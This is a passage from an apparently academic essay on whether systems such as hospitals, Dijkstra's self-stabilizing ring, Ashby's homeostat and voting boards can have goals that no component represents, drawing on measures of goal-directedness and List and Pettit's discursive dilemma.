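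These additions give different results for thermostats, which benefit their users but neither go round obstacles nor maintain themselves. The hospital does well on all of them. It pays for its own work, its survival benefits its patients, it maintains itself, and it may spend its reserve on a new boiler, which raises its risk of closing this year but lowers it later. So the marble example shows that persistence and plasticity are not enough for a goal, but it gives us no reason to deny that the hospital has one.

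To explain where persistence and plasticity come from, the biologist Daniel McShea argues in *Upper-directed systems* (2012) that every seemingly goal-directed system consists of something that moves within a larger structure. In *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016), he adds that the larger structure only partly directs the thing inside it, and that goal-directedness arises when this direction and the thing's freedom to wander are in balance. A marble in a smooth bowl presumably has too little freedom to be goal-directed. The theory fits a clerk whose hospital's rules guide her without dictating every movement. But if it is right, a hospital that aims at survival would also need something larger to direct it, perhaps the ministry or the market for medical care.

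Another difficulty is that people's goals don't always produce regular behaviour. Okasha points out that someone may pursue a goal briefly and then give up or want something else. She still had the goal while it lasted. Defenders of the regulation criterion can restrict it to the period when she had the goal, but then they need a way to identify that period other than by her persistence.

### Goals as good predictions

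Under Dennett's intentional stance, the test of a goal attribution is whether it predicts the system's behavior, whatever is inside the system. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he replied to the complaint that this makes goals a mere convenience. He argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. Someone who knows that a man wants to catch a train can predict in a sentence what a physicist could predict only by tracking a vast number of particles.

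The spider is a hard case for this view too, because one can often predict its path by supposing that it has planned a detour. Dennett's defenders can reply that the prediction must also hold in new circumstances. The planning hypothesis fails when an experimenter changes the horizontal lines, which is how the spider's rule was discovered. Okasha notes that if something behaved in every possible test as though it had intentions, no experiment could show that it lacked them. Whether it would then really have intentions is a philosophical question, and Dennett thinks there is no sharp line.

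*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the idea into a measurement by comparing two hypotheses about a system. A "device" follows a rule that connects its inputs with its outputs, and an "agent" chooses its outputs to achieve some goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the hypothesis that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A program that plays Go well is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the long list of numbers needed to describe its mechanism. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

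Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypothesis, and D its probability under the device hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start with equal odds, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D). Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it takes the shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of D or A for each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better fit.

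| Path of the triangle | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row means odds of more than 900 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The third row shows that it can be an agent even if it is clumsy. The method allows only two explanations, agent or device, so it classifies the random walk as a device with probability 0.92 even though neither explains it well. The result can also depend on what the observer allows an agent to do. In another trial, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Its misfit was 64.49 as a device,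 30.30 as an agent that could change its goal, and 92.14 as an agent that couldn't.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. They express the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. For each level of success that the system could achieve, they construct the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, and compare it with random guessing. The result is its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

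MEG = the maximum, over these policies, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, one adds up their terms.

The smallest example in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each candidate policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where a higher β means the mouse pursues the cheese more reliably. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The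 mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, about 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and a mouse that goes left or right at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding cheese so reliably is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

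One of their theorems implies that if a system's decisions can affect one outcome only through another, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its MEG for the final one. If the hospital's decisions can affect its patients only by keeping it open, then its MEG for staying open is at least as high as its MEG for treating patients. A high MEG for survival therefore cannot show that survival is the hospital's top goal, since the hospital might want to survive only for the sake of its patients.

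### The triviality problem

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the thing does and 0 to everything else. A constant function fits even more easily, because if every outcome has the same utility, no other action could have been better. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a utility of zero for everything is consistent with the behaviour of every system. It adds that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees could have the goal of doing so, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. If a thing has a goal whenever some utility function fits its behaviour, we learn nothing about a hospital from being told that it has a goal.

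The method of Orseau and colleagues deals with constant functions by requiring predictions. Under a goal that values every outcome equally, each of the triangle's four possible moves would have a probability of at most one quarter. Over the 25 steps of running in circles, this gives a misfit of at least 34.7, much worse than the device's 18.01. They propose dealing with goals tailored to fit the behavior by giving each goal a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe it. A goal that merely lists everything the system does has a very long description and so a tiny weight. In the experiments, they allowed only four goals. They also found that if devices incur a penalty for computing time while agents incur none for planning, too many things may look like agents, and they suggest squaring the weights of the goals to compensate. How easily a system counts as an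 agent therefore depends partly on penalties that the researchers choose.

MEG gives a constant utility function a score of zero, since it predicts behaviour no better than random guessing. But a function tailored to the behaviour can still score highly. For example, a mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and its MEG for cheese is 0. If the utility function may refer to the mouse's own movements, however, a function that rewards going left predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly and gives it the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes and excluding the system's own actions. They accept that the result depends heavily on which outcomes one chooses, so a low score may only mean that the right outcome was not measured.

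They also found that a goal scores lower if it is easy to achieve. In a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind, the best policy's score for reaching the target fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four, because many other policies would then have reached it too. Similarly, the hospital's eighty years of survival would be poor evidence that it aims to survive if a large endowment would have kept it open almost regardless of what its offices did. Its survival is better evidence if most hospitals in its position have closed.

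### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that there are many ways to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want cheese, or this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and someone has to specify which before measuring anything. Another is that systems influence one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

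The difficulty of the calculation is a practical problem. Nobody can calculate the exact value of most chess positions either, but that value does not depend on who is looking at the board. The problem of description is more serious, though experiments can often help with it. For example, an experimenter can test whether the mouse still runs for a different piece of cheese, or after it has been fed.

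Abel and colleagues apply a similar argument to agency in general. An agent, they say, must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that one can judge each of these only relative to a "reference frame", by which they mean a set of prior choices:

- Someone has to decide where the agent ends. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or not.
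- Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model.
- Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on the principle one uses to dismiss trivial ones.
- A rule that always gives the same response to the same situation is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

They call these choices arbitrary and conclude that whether something is an agent always depends on the frame. Their argument is purely philosophical, since they leave an exact definition of a frame to later work.

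A realist, who thinks that facts about goals don't depend on what observers believe, can agree that these choices matter but deny that they are arbitrary. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passing train, but once an observer chooses the platform, the speed is fixed. Likewise, the mouse's MEG for cheese is 0.19 whoever calculates it. Often the question settles the choice. Someone who draws the boundary around the hospital and then around its finance office is asking two different questions, so the answers may differ. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* suggests that a part which can maintain itself only inside a larger unit is a poor candidate for goal-directedness. That seems too hasty for an office, which can pursue solvency even if it could not exist outside the hospital.

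The choice of a principle for dismissing trivial goals is harder to defend as objective. Abel and colleagues mention selecting frames by their power to predict or explain, but think it is unclear which principles are defensible. A realist can answer that some goals fit only the behaviour already observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions on a system might separate its true goals from spurious ones. Similar interventions can help decide whether a goal belongs to the whole system or to one of its parts.

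Okasha questions whether the processes called "goal-directed" have anything in common beyond reminding us of someone pursuing an aim. Biologists and philosophers have applied the term to the growth of embryos, the control of body temperature, foraging, and the writing of articles. We cannot learn how a salamander regrows a leg by studying how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks that goal-directedness is a real feature of the world only if the processes share some inner mechanism, and that representation of the goal is the most promising candidate. Someone who favours the regulation criterion could reply that clocks have something real in common even though a spring, a pendulum or a quartz crystal can drive them.

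Realists need not claim that every question about a goal has an answer. If a hospital has never faced a merger, its files and past conduct may not settle whether it aims to preserve itself as an organisation or only to preserve its name. It could still be a fact that the hospital aims to stay open.

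## Regulation without a component that represents the goal

By the regulation criterion, a hospital could aim at survival even if none of its offices does. This is hard to check in a hospital, because any clerk or trustee might privately have the hospital's survival in mind. A few simple machines make a better test, because we can list everything each one can detect and do.

### Dijkstra's ring

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra studied processes that share something only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. Enforcing this limit is fairly easy if every process can consult a common record of the whole system's state. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) took the harder case, in which there is no such record and each process can exchange information only with its neighbours. He wrote that "local actions taken on account of local information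 must accomplish a global objective".

The systems of this kind that Dijkstra knew could stay in a faulty state forever after an error. He called a system self-stabilizing if some part of it can always move and it reaches a correct state after finitely many moves, wherever it starts and whatever order its parts move in. It was far from obvious that any interesting system had this property. In an earlier manuscript, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), he recalled spending many months alternately trying to find one and trying to prove that none existed.

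His simplest solution is a ring of numbered machines, starting with machine 0. Each holds a whole number from 0 to K − 1, and can read only its own number and that of the machine to its left. The last machine is to the left of machine 0. There are two rules:

- Machine 0 may move when its number equals the last machine's. It then adds 1 to its own number modulo K, which means that it goes back to 0 after K − 1.
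- Any other machine may move when its number differs from the one on its left. It then copies that number.

The ring is in a correct state when exactly one machine may move. Permission to move then travels round the ring, and each machine can use the printer when its turn comes. If several machines may move, an imaginary "daemon" picks which one moves.

Suppose there are four machines, K is 4, and a fault has left them holding 0, 2, 1 and 3. The table shows one way the ring can recover.

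| Numbers held by machines 0 to 3 | Machines that may move | How many | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2,1,3) | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | Machine 3 copies the 1 |
| (0,2,1,1) | 1 and 2 | 2 | Machine 2 copies the 2 |
| (0,2,2,1) | 1 and 3 | 2 | Machine 1 copies the 0 |
| (0,0,2,1) | 2 and 3 | 2 | Machine 2 copies the 0 |
| (0,0,0,1) | 3 | 1 | Machine 3 copies the 0 |

The ring is then at (0,0,0,0), where only machine 0 may move, then at (1,0,0,0), where only machine 1 may move, and so on forever. If the daemon had picked machine 3 in the third row, the ring would have reached (0,2,2,2), which is already correct.

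The ring always recovers partly because at least one machine is always allowed to move. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains, if none of machines 1, 2 and 3 may move, all the numbers are equal, so machine 0 may move. The number of machines that may move also never increases, because a machine that moves loses its own permission and can give permission only to the machine on its right.

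Surplus permissions eventually disappear. Machines 1, 2 and 3 hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers, say 2, is missing among them. Only machine 0 can introduce a new number. It can't stay still forever, because the others would keep copying until machine 3 held machine 0's number, and then machine 0 could move. So at some point machine 0 holds 2 and no other machine does. It can't move again until machine 3 also holds 2, and the 2 can get there only through machines 1 and 2. When it arrives, all four machines hold 2, and only machine 0 may move.

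None of the machines can detect whether the ring is in a correct state, because whatever two numbers a machine reads, the other two could make the state correct or faulty. In the last four rows of the table, machine 0 reads its own 0 and machine 3's 1 each time, but the first three states are faulty and the last is correct. Similarly, if machine 2 holds a 1 and reads a 3 on its left, the ring could be at (3,3,1,1), which is correct, or at (0,3,1,2), which is faulty.

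The daemon chooses which machine moves, but it doesn't direct the ring's recovery, because the proof holds for any choices, including those that keep the ring faulty for as long as possible. Dijkstra also showed in 1973 that the ring doesn't need a daemon. The machines can adjust themselves at their own speeds, as long as two neighbours never access the same number at the same moment.

### Why one machine is different

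The other candidate for a component that represents the goal is machine 0, which has its own rule. Dijkstra found that, in general, a ring of identical machines cannot be relied on to settle to one machine that may move. If all four machines follow the same rule and start at (0,1,0,1), machines 0 and 2 are in the same situation. When the daemon picks one and then the other, they make the same move, because they aren't neighbours and the first move doesn't affect the second. The daemon can then do the same with machines 1 and 3. After each pair of moves, opposite machines match again, so the number of machines that may move is always even and never settles to one. Giving one machine a different rule breaks this symmetry. It also introduces new numbers. If every machine only copied its neighbour, the ring would halt as soon as all the numbers were equal.

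This gives machine 0 a special function, but it doesn't make the ring's recovery its goal. We can see this by letting the machines hold only the numbers 0 and 1. Machine 0 has the same rule as before, except that it now counts modulo 2. Starting from (0,1,0,1), let machines 3, 2, 1 and 0 move in that order. Three machines may move at every step, and the ring ends up at (1,0,1,0), from which the same order of moves takes it back to where it began. The fault can go on circulating for ever, and machine 0 goes on adding 1 whenever its number equals machine 3's. Nothing in it registers the failure. (Three numbers are enough for four machines, as *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K=N* (1999) confirms.)

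Chance can also replace the exceptional machine. *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015) describes a protocol in which permissions are called tokens, and each machine that holds one is equally likely to keep it or pass it clockwise. *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011) explains that the tokens annihilate in pairs. Since their number is always odd, exactly one eventually remains, with probability 1. The machines in this ring are identical, so if one had the goal, they all would, but none of them can count the tokens.

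### Ashby's homeostat

Dijkstra designed his rules in advance to work together, whereas Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, described a machine whose parts come to work together by trial and error. Ashby, a psychiatrist, built this machine, which he called the homeostat, to test his explanation of how a brain could be a mechanism and still adapt.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends out a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre. The currents from all four units act on each magnet, and each unit has settings that determine the direction and strength of the currents it receives. With some combinations of settings, the magnets rest in the centre and return there after a push. With others, a small push makes them swing further and further out.

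Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which apply settings that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. When the unit's magnet has turned by about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back. So a unit responds to the currents that reach it and to whether its own magnet has gone too far. The four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of positions, and no unit contains a list of the combinations that keep all the magnets within their limits. The switches keep moving as long as some magnet is past its limit, and stop when they reach one of these combinations. Ashby called this "ultrastability".

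In one experiment, Ashby connected two units and reversed the current by which unit 1 acted on unit 2. The magnets swung out, and unit 1's switch moved to a new position. By chance, this position reversed unit 2's effect on unit 1, so the two reversals cancelled out and the magnets came back to rest. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the switch had to move three steps before the magnets came to rest. Unit 1 could not detect that anyone had changed its connection to unit 2, but its switch compensated for the change.

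Ashby concluded that stability belongs to a system as a whole and "can be assigned to no part of it". He illustrated this with a gas thermostat, in which a capsule swells with heat and moves a lever, the lever turns a tap, and the tap controls the flame that heats the capsule. How all these links combine determines whether the thermostat steadies the temperature or drives it further and further from where it should be. An engineer could know everything about all but one of the links and still not know which it would do. Ashby added that joining two unstable systems can produce a stable one.

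In one respect the homeostat is a less convincing example than the ring. "Every magnet is within 45 degrees of the centre" is just four conditions, and a unit registers each one. A sceptic could therefore say that the homeostat has no goal beyond the four goals of its units, although no unit registers whether the four settings together make disturbances die away. The ring's condition can't be split up in this way. Whatever a machine reads is compatible with a correct state, so no machine's check could reveal a fault, and four separate checks would reveal no more than one.

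### Set points and settling points

A thermostat and a homeostat can both be steady, but not necessarily in the same way. A set point is a target value that some state of the system encodes and that the system compares with the actual value. A settling point is the value at which various influences balance without any target.

Researchers who study body weight disagree about whether a set point or a settling point explains why many people's weight stays roughly constant. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* compares a set point to cruise control, which returns a car to the chosen speed until someone chooses another. On the settling-point view, weight results from diet, way of life and constitution, and nothing in the body specifies what it should be. Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, report that there is no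 consensus and describe a third model, which has an upper and a lower set point with a settling point between them.

A steady value may be a set point, which the system acts to restore, or a settling point, where opposing effects balance. A lasting change in circumstances may show which it is, even when steadiness alone doesn't. Suppose the hospital's waiting list stays at about two hundred people because patients go elsewhere when it gets longer. If a new housing estate doubles the number of patients, the list will settle at a greater length, and nobody will try to bring it back to two hundred. But the finance office has a set point for its reserve, sixty days' expenses, and will build the reserve back up to that level if the hospital's costs double.

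Like the third model of body weight, each unit of the homeostat has a built-in limit on either side, and between the limits its magnet comes to rest where the currents balance. The homeostat's final combination of switch positions is a settling point, since no unit has a target combination and a different disturbance would have led to a different one. The ring has no set point either, but unlike the waiting list, it always returns to having exactly one machine that may move. A system can therefore regulate a condition precisely without encoding a target for it.

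### Joint encoding and no encoding

A system may have no single component with a certain goal either because many components encode the goal together or because nothing encodes it. These cases are easy to confuse because examining the components one at a time won't reveal the goal in either case.

A heating system could have three dials, set to 7, 5 and 8. Each dial pulls on a lever with as many units of force as its setting, a thermometer pulls the other way with one unit for each degree, and the heater burns as long as the dials pull harder. The system keeps the room at 20 degrees. The three dials together encode this target, though none does alone, and turning the second dial from 5 to 7 raises it to 22.

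The brain may regulate body weight in a similar way. According to *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity*, researchers who believe that body weight has a set point think the hypothalamus encodes it, particularly in a region where some neurons stimulate appetite and others suppress it. Both kinds respond to leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue. If the target depends on the balance between the two populations, then no single neuron represents it. The review also mentions evidence that the set point can rise after long overeating, which makes a set point harder to distinguish from a settling point.

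The ring has no joint encoding of this kind. If its numbers encoded the condition it restores, some other set of numbers should make it restore a different condition, as turning a dial does. But the four machines have 4⁴, or 256, possible joint states, and from every one of them the ring returns to having exactly one machine able to move. The numbers therefore can't specify which condition the ring restores.

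The rules help to determine what the ring restores, and a reader who studies them can work out what that is, but this may not mean that the rules encode it. Machine 2's rule is only an instruction to copy, and the ring that never recovers has the same instruction. To predict recovery, one also needs to know how many machines there are and how high they can count. If the rules and these numbers together encode what the ring restores, it is hard to see why the shape of a bowl doesn't encode the place where a ball comes to rest.

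The hospital may contain something of each kind. The scattered pages of its flood plan are like the three dials, but the instructions its offices follow may be more like the ring's rules. An auditor who collected all the instructions might be able to work out that the hospital will last, yet not find survival among the goals they set, individually or together.

Roger Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of a famous 1970 cybernetics paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which seems to rule out regulation without representation. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the paper proves this only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In their own theorem, an observer can interpret anything that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But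 the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, not a property of the system alone. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a regulator to represent its goal, because the beliefs are about the environment and the goal is specified separately, as a "good set" of states that somebody has picked out.

### Whether the goal is really the designer's

Virgo and colleagues say that the person who picks out the good set may be a designer with a specification or a biologist with a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history. They don't consider the set a physical property of the system, because it concerns what should happen. This supports an obvious objection to saying that the ring has a goal. Dijkstra wrote that he had chosen which states to count as legitimate, and only his choice makes it an error for three machines to be able to move. The objection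 is that if something succeeds only by a standard somebody else chose, the goal belongs to whoever chose the standard.

The claim about error is plausible, since nothing in the ring makes (0,2,1,3) worse than (0,0,0,0). But Dijkstra didn't choose which conditions the finished ring restores. If he had declared that the numbers should always be equal, the ring would still have left (0,0,0,0) at the next move. If he had decided after building it that he wanted two machines to be able to move, it would have kept returning to states in which only one can.

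The inference from where a goal came from to what has it is weaker. The clerk chases unpaid bills because the hospital gave her that job, but she still has the goal. An engineer or a captain gave Rosenblueth and colleagues' torpedo its target, but the torpedo itself turns when the ship turns. Where a goal came from and what has it now are different questions. This distinction will not satisfy someone who thinks that having a goal requires a standard of success of one's own.

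It is harder to attribute the homeostat's goal entirely to its designer. After Ashby finished the machine, he thought of joining two of its magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. When he did, the system became unstable, the switches moved, and it found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. It became unstable again when he removed the fibre, which shows that the new settings depended on it. Ashby can't have specified that equilibrium when he built the machine, because he hadn't yet thought of the fibre. But he chose the 45-degree limits and wanted a machine that would find *some* equilibrium, so one could still attribute that more general goal to him.

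The objection is much weaker for the hospital, since nobody designed the three offices to keep it in existence. In any case, attributing the goal to a designer places it outside the system rather than in one of its parts.

### Whether the condition is only an attractor

An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards and then doesn't leave. The ring's correct states are an attractor that it reaches from all 256 starting points, and one could say that its supposed goal is nothing more than this. Ashby would not have objected, since he thought that one may describe any stable system as goal-seeking, even a pendulum, which pulls to the left when one pushes it to the right. Most people would think this standard too low, since a ball in a bowl would also meet it.

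But anything that reliably restores a condition has an attractor in this sense. A mammal's body temperature returns to normal after a chill, yet it is still a model case of regulation. The objection therefore depends on finding something that genuine goals involve and the ring lacks, which isn't difficult. Nothing in the ring measures how far it is from a correct state, and it has no second method to use if the first fails. With only two numbers available, it can pass the same fault round indefinitely.

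A ball that rolls off a dome does nothing to change the dome's shape, but the homeostat changes its own settings when a deviation grows large enough. Ashby compared it with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons on its wings. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes any slight roll worse until the aeroplane turns over. A homeostat with the same faulty connection would also make the roll worse at first, but once the deviation was large enough, its switches would move until they reached a setting that brought the aeroplane level.

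One can still describe the magnets and switches together as a single system that moves towards certain states, as Ashby did, so the word "attractor" is accurate for the homeostat too. But it doesn't distinguish a system that follows one fixed pattern of behaviour from one that drops a pattern that isn't working.

### Which criteria the two systems meet

The ring fails the representation criterion because neither a single machine nor all four together represent the goal. It meets the basic regulation criterion because it restores the same condition after any disturbance to its numbers, but it fails the stricter form that Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed because no margin of error controls what it does. Supposing that the ring "wants" exactly one machine to be able to move correctly predicts where it will end up, but the two rules predict that too, along with what each machine will do on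 its turn, so the supposition adds little. Whether the ring counts as an agent is a further question.

For the homeostat, the answers depend on which goal is meant. Each unit has a limit built into its relay and responds when its own magnet passes that limit, so a unit arguably meets even the stricter form of the regulation criterion in regulating its own magnet. The equilibrium of the whole system meets only the basic form, and nothing encodes it. The case from prediction is stronger for the homeostat than for the ring. An observer who expected the homeostat to regain its balance would have been right even in the case of the glass fibre, whereas working this out from the mechanism would have required knowing the settings at the switches' hundred positions.

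Anyone who thinks a goal must be encoded must therefore deny that the ring has one. Someone who thinks restoring a condition is enough can say the ring has a goal, but can't then insist that one of the machines must have the same goal.

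## Group decisions that no member supports

Unlike the machines in Dijkstra's ring, the people who run an organisation have opinions about what it should do. The organisation can still set out to do something that every one of them opposes. Three people taking an ordinary majority vote are enough for this to happen.

### The trustees' vote

Suppose the hospital has three trustees, Ames, Bell and Cole, who must decide whether to open a new wing. They agree that it should open if and only if the district needs it, the hospital can afford it, and there are enough nurses to staff it. But Ames thinks there are too few nurses, Bell thinks the wing would cost too much, and Cole thinks the district doesn't need it.

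| | Needed? | Affordable? | Possible to staff? | Open the wing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bell | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cole | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the trustees vote on the wing itself, they reject it unanimously. If the chair takes a vote on each condition and decides by the results, each condition passes by two votes to one and the hospital opens the wing. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern among the employee-owners of a company, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. With only two conditions, the trustees could not all oppose a wing that passed both votes, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would support the wing.

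No trustee gave the winning combination of answers, yes-yes-yes. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied cases like this, in which the combination that wins a series of separate votes is the one that the fewest people chose. Among the trustees, yes-yes-yes ties for last place with four other combinations that nobody chose, but Brams and colleagues also constructed an example with thirteen voters in which the winning combination is the only one without a supporter. They found a real case in Los Angeles County in 1990, where about 1.8 million voters faced 28 propositions at once and none of them voted for the winning combination.

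This is not very surprising, because there are more than 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. It also need not be a problem if, for example, a proposition about alcohol is unrelated to one about transport. The trustees' questions are related, though, because anyone who accepts all three conditions is committed to opening the wing.

### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. For example, a court may have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of the three judges may think the contract was valid, and two may think he broke whatever contract there was, but only one judge thinks both and would find him liable. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) argues that the same thing can happen to any group that gives reasons for its decisions, and calls this the discursive dilemma. The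 group can let the majority decide every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgements consistent and risk overruling the majority on one of them.

If the trustees let the majority decide all four questions, the hospital's official position will be that the wing meets every condition for opening and should not open. They can restore consistency by opening the wing or by overruling the majority on one of the conditions, for instance by declaring that the hospital can't afford the wing.

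A cleverer voting rule might seem to offer a way out, but List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet certain modest conditions and always keep the group consistent. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgements are complete, which means that they accept every claim or its denial. They are also consistent, so that nobody accepts both, and deductively closed, so that everybody accepts whatever follows from what they already accept. The rule that turns these judgements into the group's judgements has to meet three conditions:

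- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements of this kind.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference to the result which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

List and Pettit's theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

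To prove this, suppose the only conditions for the wing are that it is needed and affordable. Ames thinks it is both, Bell thinks it is needed but not affordable, and Cole thinks it is affordable but not needed. Then "It is needed", "It is affordable" and "It is not both" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the wing is both needed and affordable, which contradicts its rejection of "It is needed".

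The same argument works for any larger odd number of trustees if we add them in pairs, one accepting both conditions and the other rejecting both. An even number of trustees may split equally over whether the wing is both needed and affordable. Under the rule, the board must then accept both that claim and its denial, or neither.

Groups do manage to be consistent, so they must give something up. List and Pettit consider several possibilities, which would affect the trustees in different ways:

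- They could give up anonymity and let one person decide. If that person is Ames, the wing stays shut.
- They could give up systematicity by voting only on the conditions and deducing the rest. The wing then opens.
- They could give up completeness by accepting a claim only if a large enough majority supports it. With k questions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The trustees have four questions, so they would need more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three. The hospital would then reject the wing and take no view on any of the conditions.
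- They could give up universal domain and hope that their opinions never clash in this way. Majority voting is safe for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. But each trustee is alone in rejecting one of the conditions, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends.

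Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, but the trustees who give it up by treating their reasons and their conclusion differently get a decision that all of them think is wrong. List and Pettit call the condition demanding, and it is hard to see why a board should treat its reasons and its conclusion alike.

### The argument that groups have attitudes of their own

A group agent is a group that forms judgements and aims of its own through some procedure and acts on them. Pettit thinks the discursive dilemma shows that there are such groups. His argument has roughly these steps:

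1. A group with a common purpose has to make judgements about how to pursue it, and over time it builds up a record of them.
2. Sooner or later the record will commit the group to one answer to a new question, and its members may favour another.
3. A group that let such contradictions stand could not pursue its purpose effectively, or convince anyone that it was doing so.
4. So the group must keep its judgements consistent, even if it sometimes has to depart from what most or all of its members think about a particular question.
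5. Something that forms judgements and intentions, keeps them consistent over time and acts on them is an agent, unless there is some special reason to deny it.
6. There is no such reason in the case of these groups, so they are agents with attitudes of their own.

The first two steps make the dilemma much more common than the courtroom example suggests. The trustees might vote on the need for a wing in January, on its cost in March and on staffing in June, and only discover in September what they have committed themselves to. Pettit's example is a political party that promises not to raise taxes, later promises to spend more on defence, and then has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. If the majority votes for that too, the party will be ridiculed for inconsistency, even though each member may have voted consistently. The party could revise an earlier promise instead, but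 if it did so every time, nobody would have reason to take its promises seriously.

The fifth step is the most controversial. Pettit assumes that something is an agent because of how it is organised, whatever it is made of. He points out that there is nothing inherently mental about the biological material of a brain either. He admits that groups are unusual agents, which he describes as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". They have no perception or memory apart from their members', and they form views only on matters that concern their purpose. Someone who thinks that only a living creature can want anything will reject this step, but that disagreement is about what a goal is and has little to do with voting.

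Even so, the trustees' vote seems to refute one simple view of groups. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor, and that a group believes something only in the sense that all or most of its members do. If the hospital has resolved to open the wing and is hiring architects, it is natural to say that the hospital intends to open it. On Quinton's account, most of the trustees should then think the wing should open, but none of them does.

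Pettit is careful to say that there is nothing mysterious about the resolution. Anyone who copied the trustees' opinions and their readiness to accept the procedure would also copy the hospital's judgement. That judgement depends entirely on the trustees, even though it is not the judgement of any of them.

### Whether the members' intentions are enough

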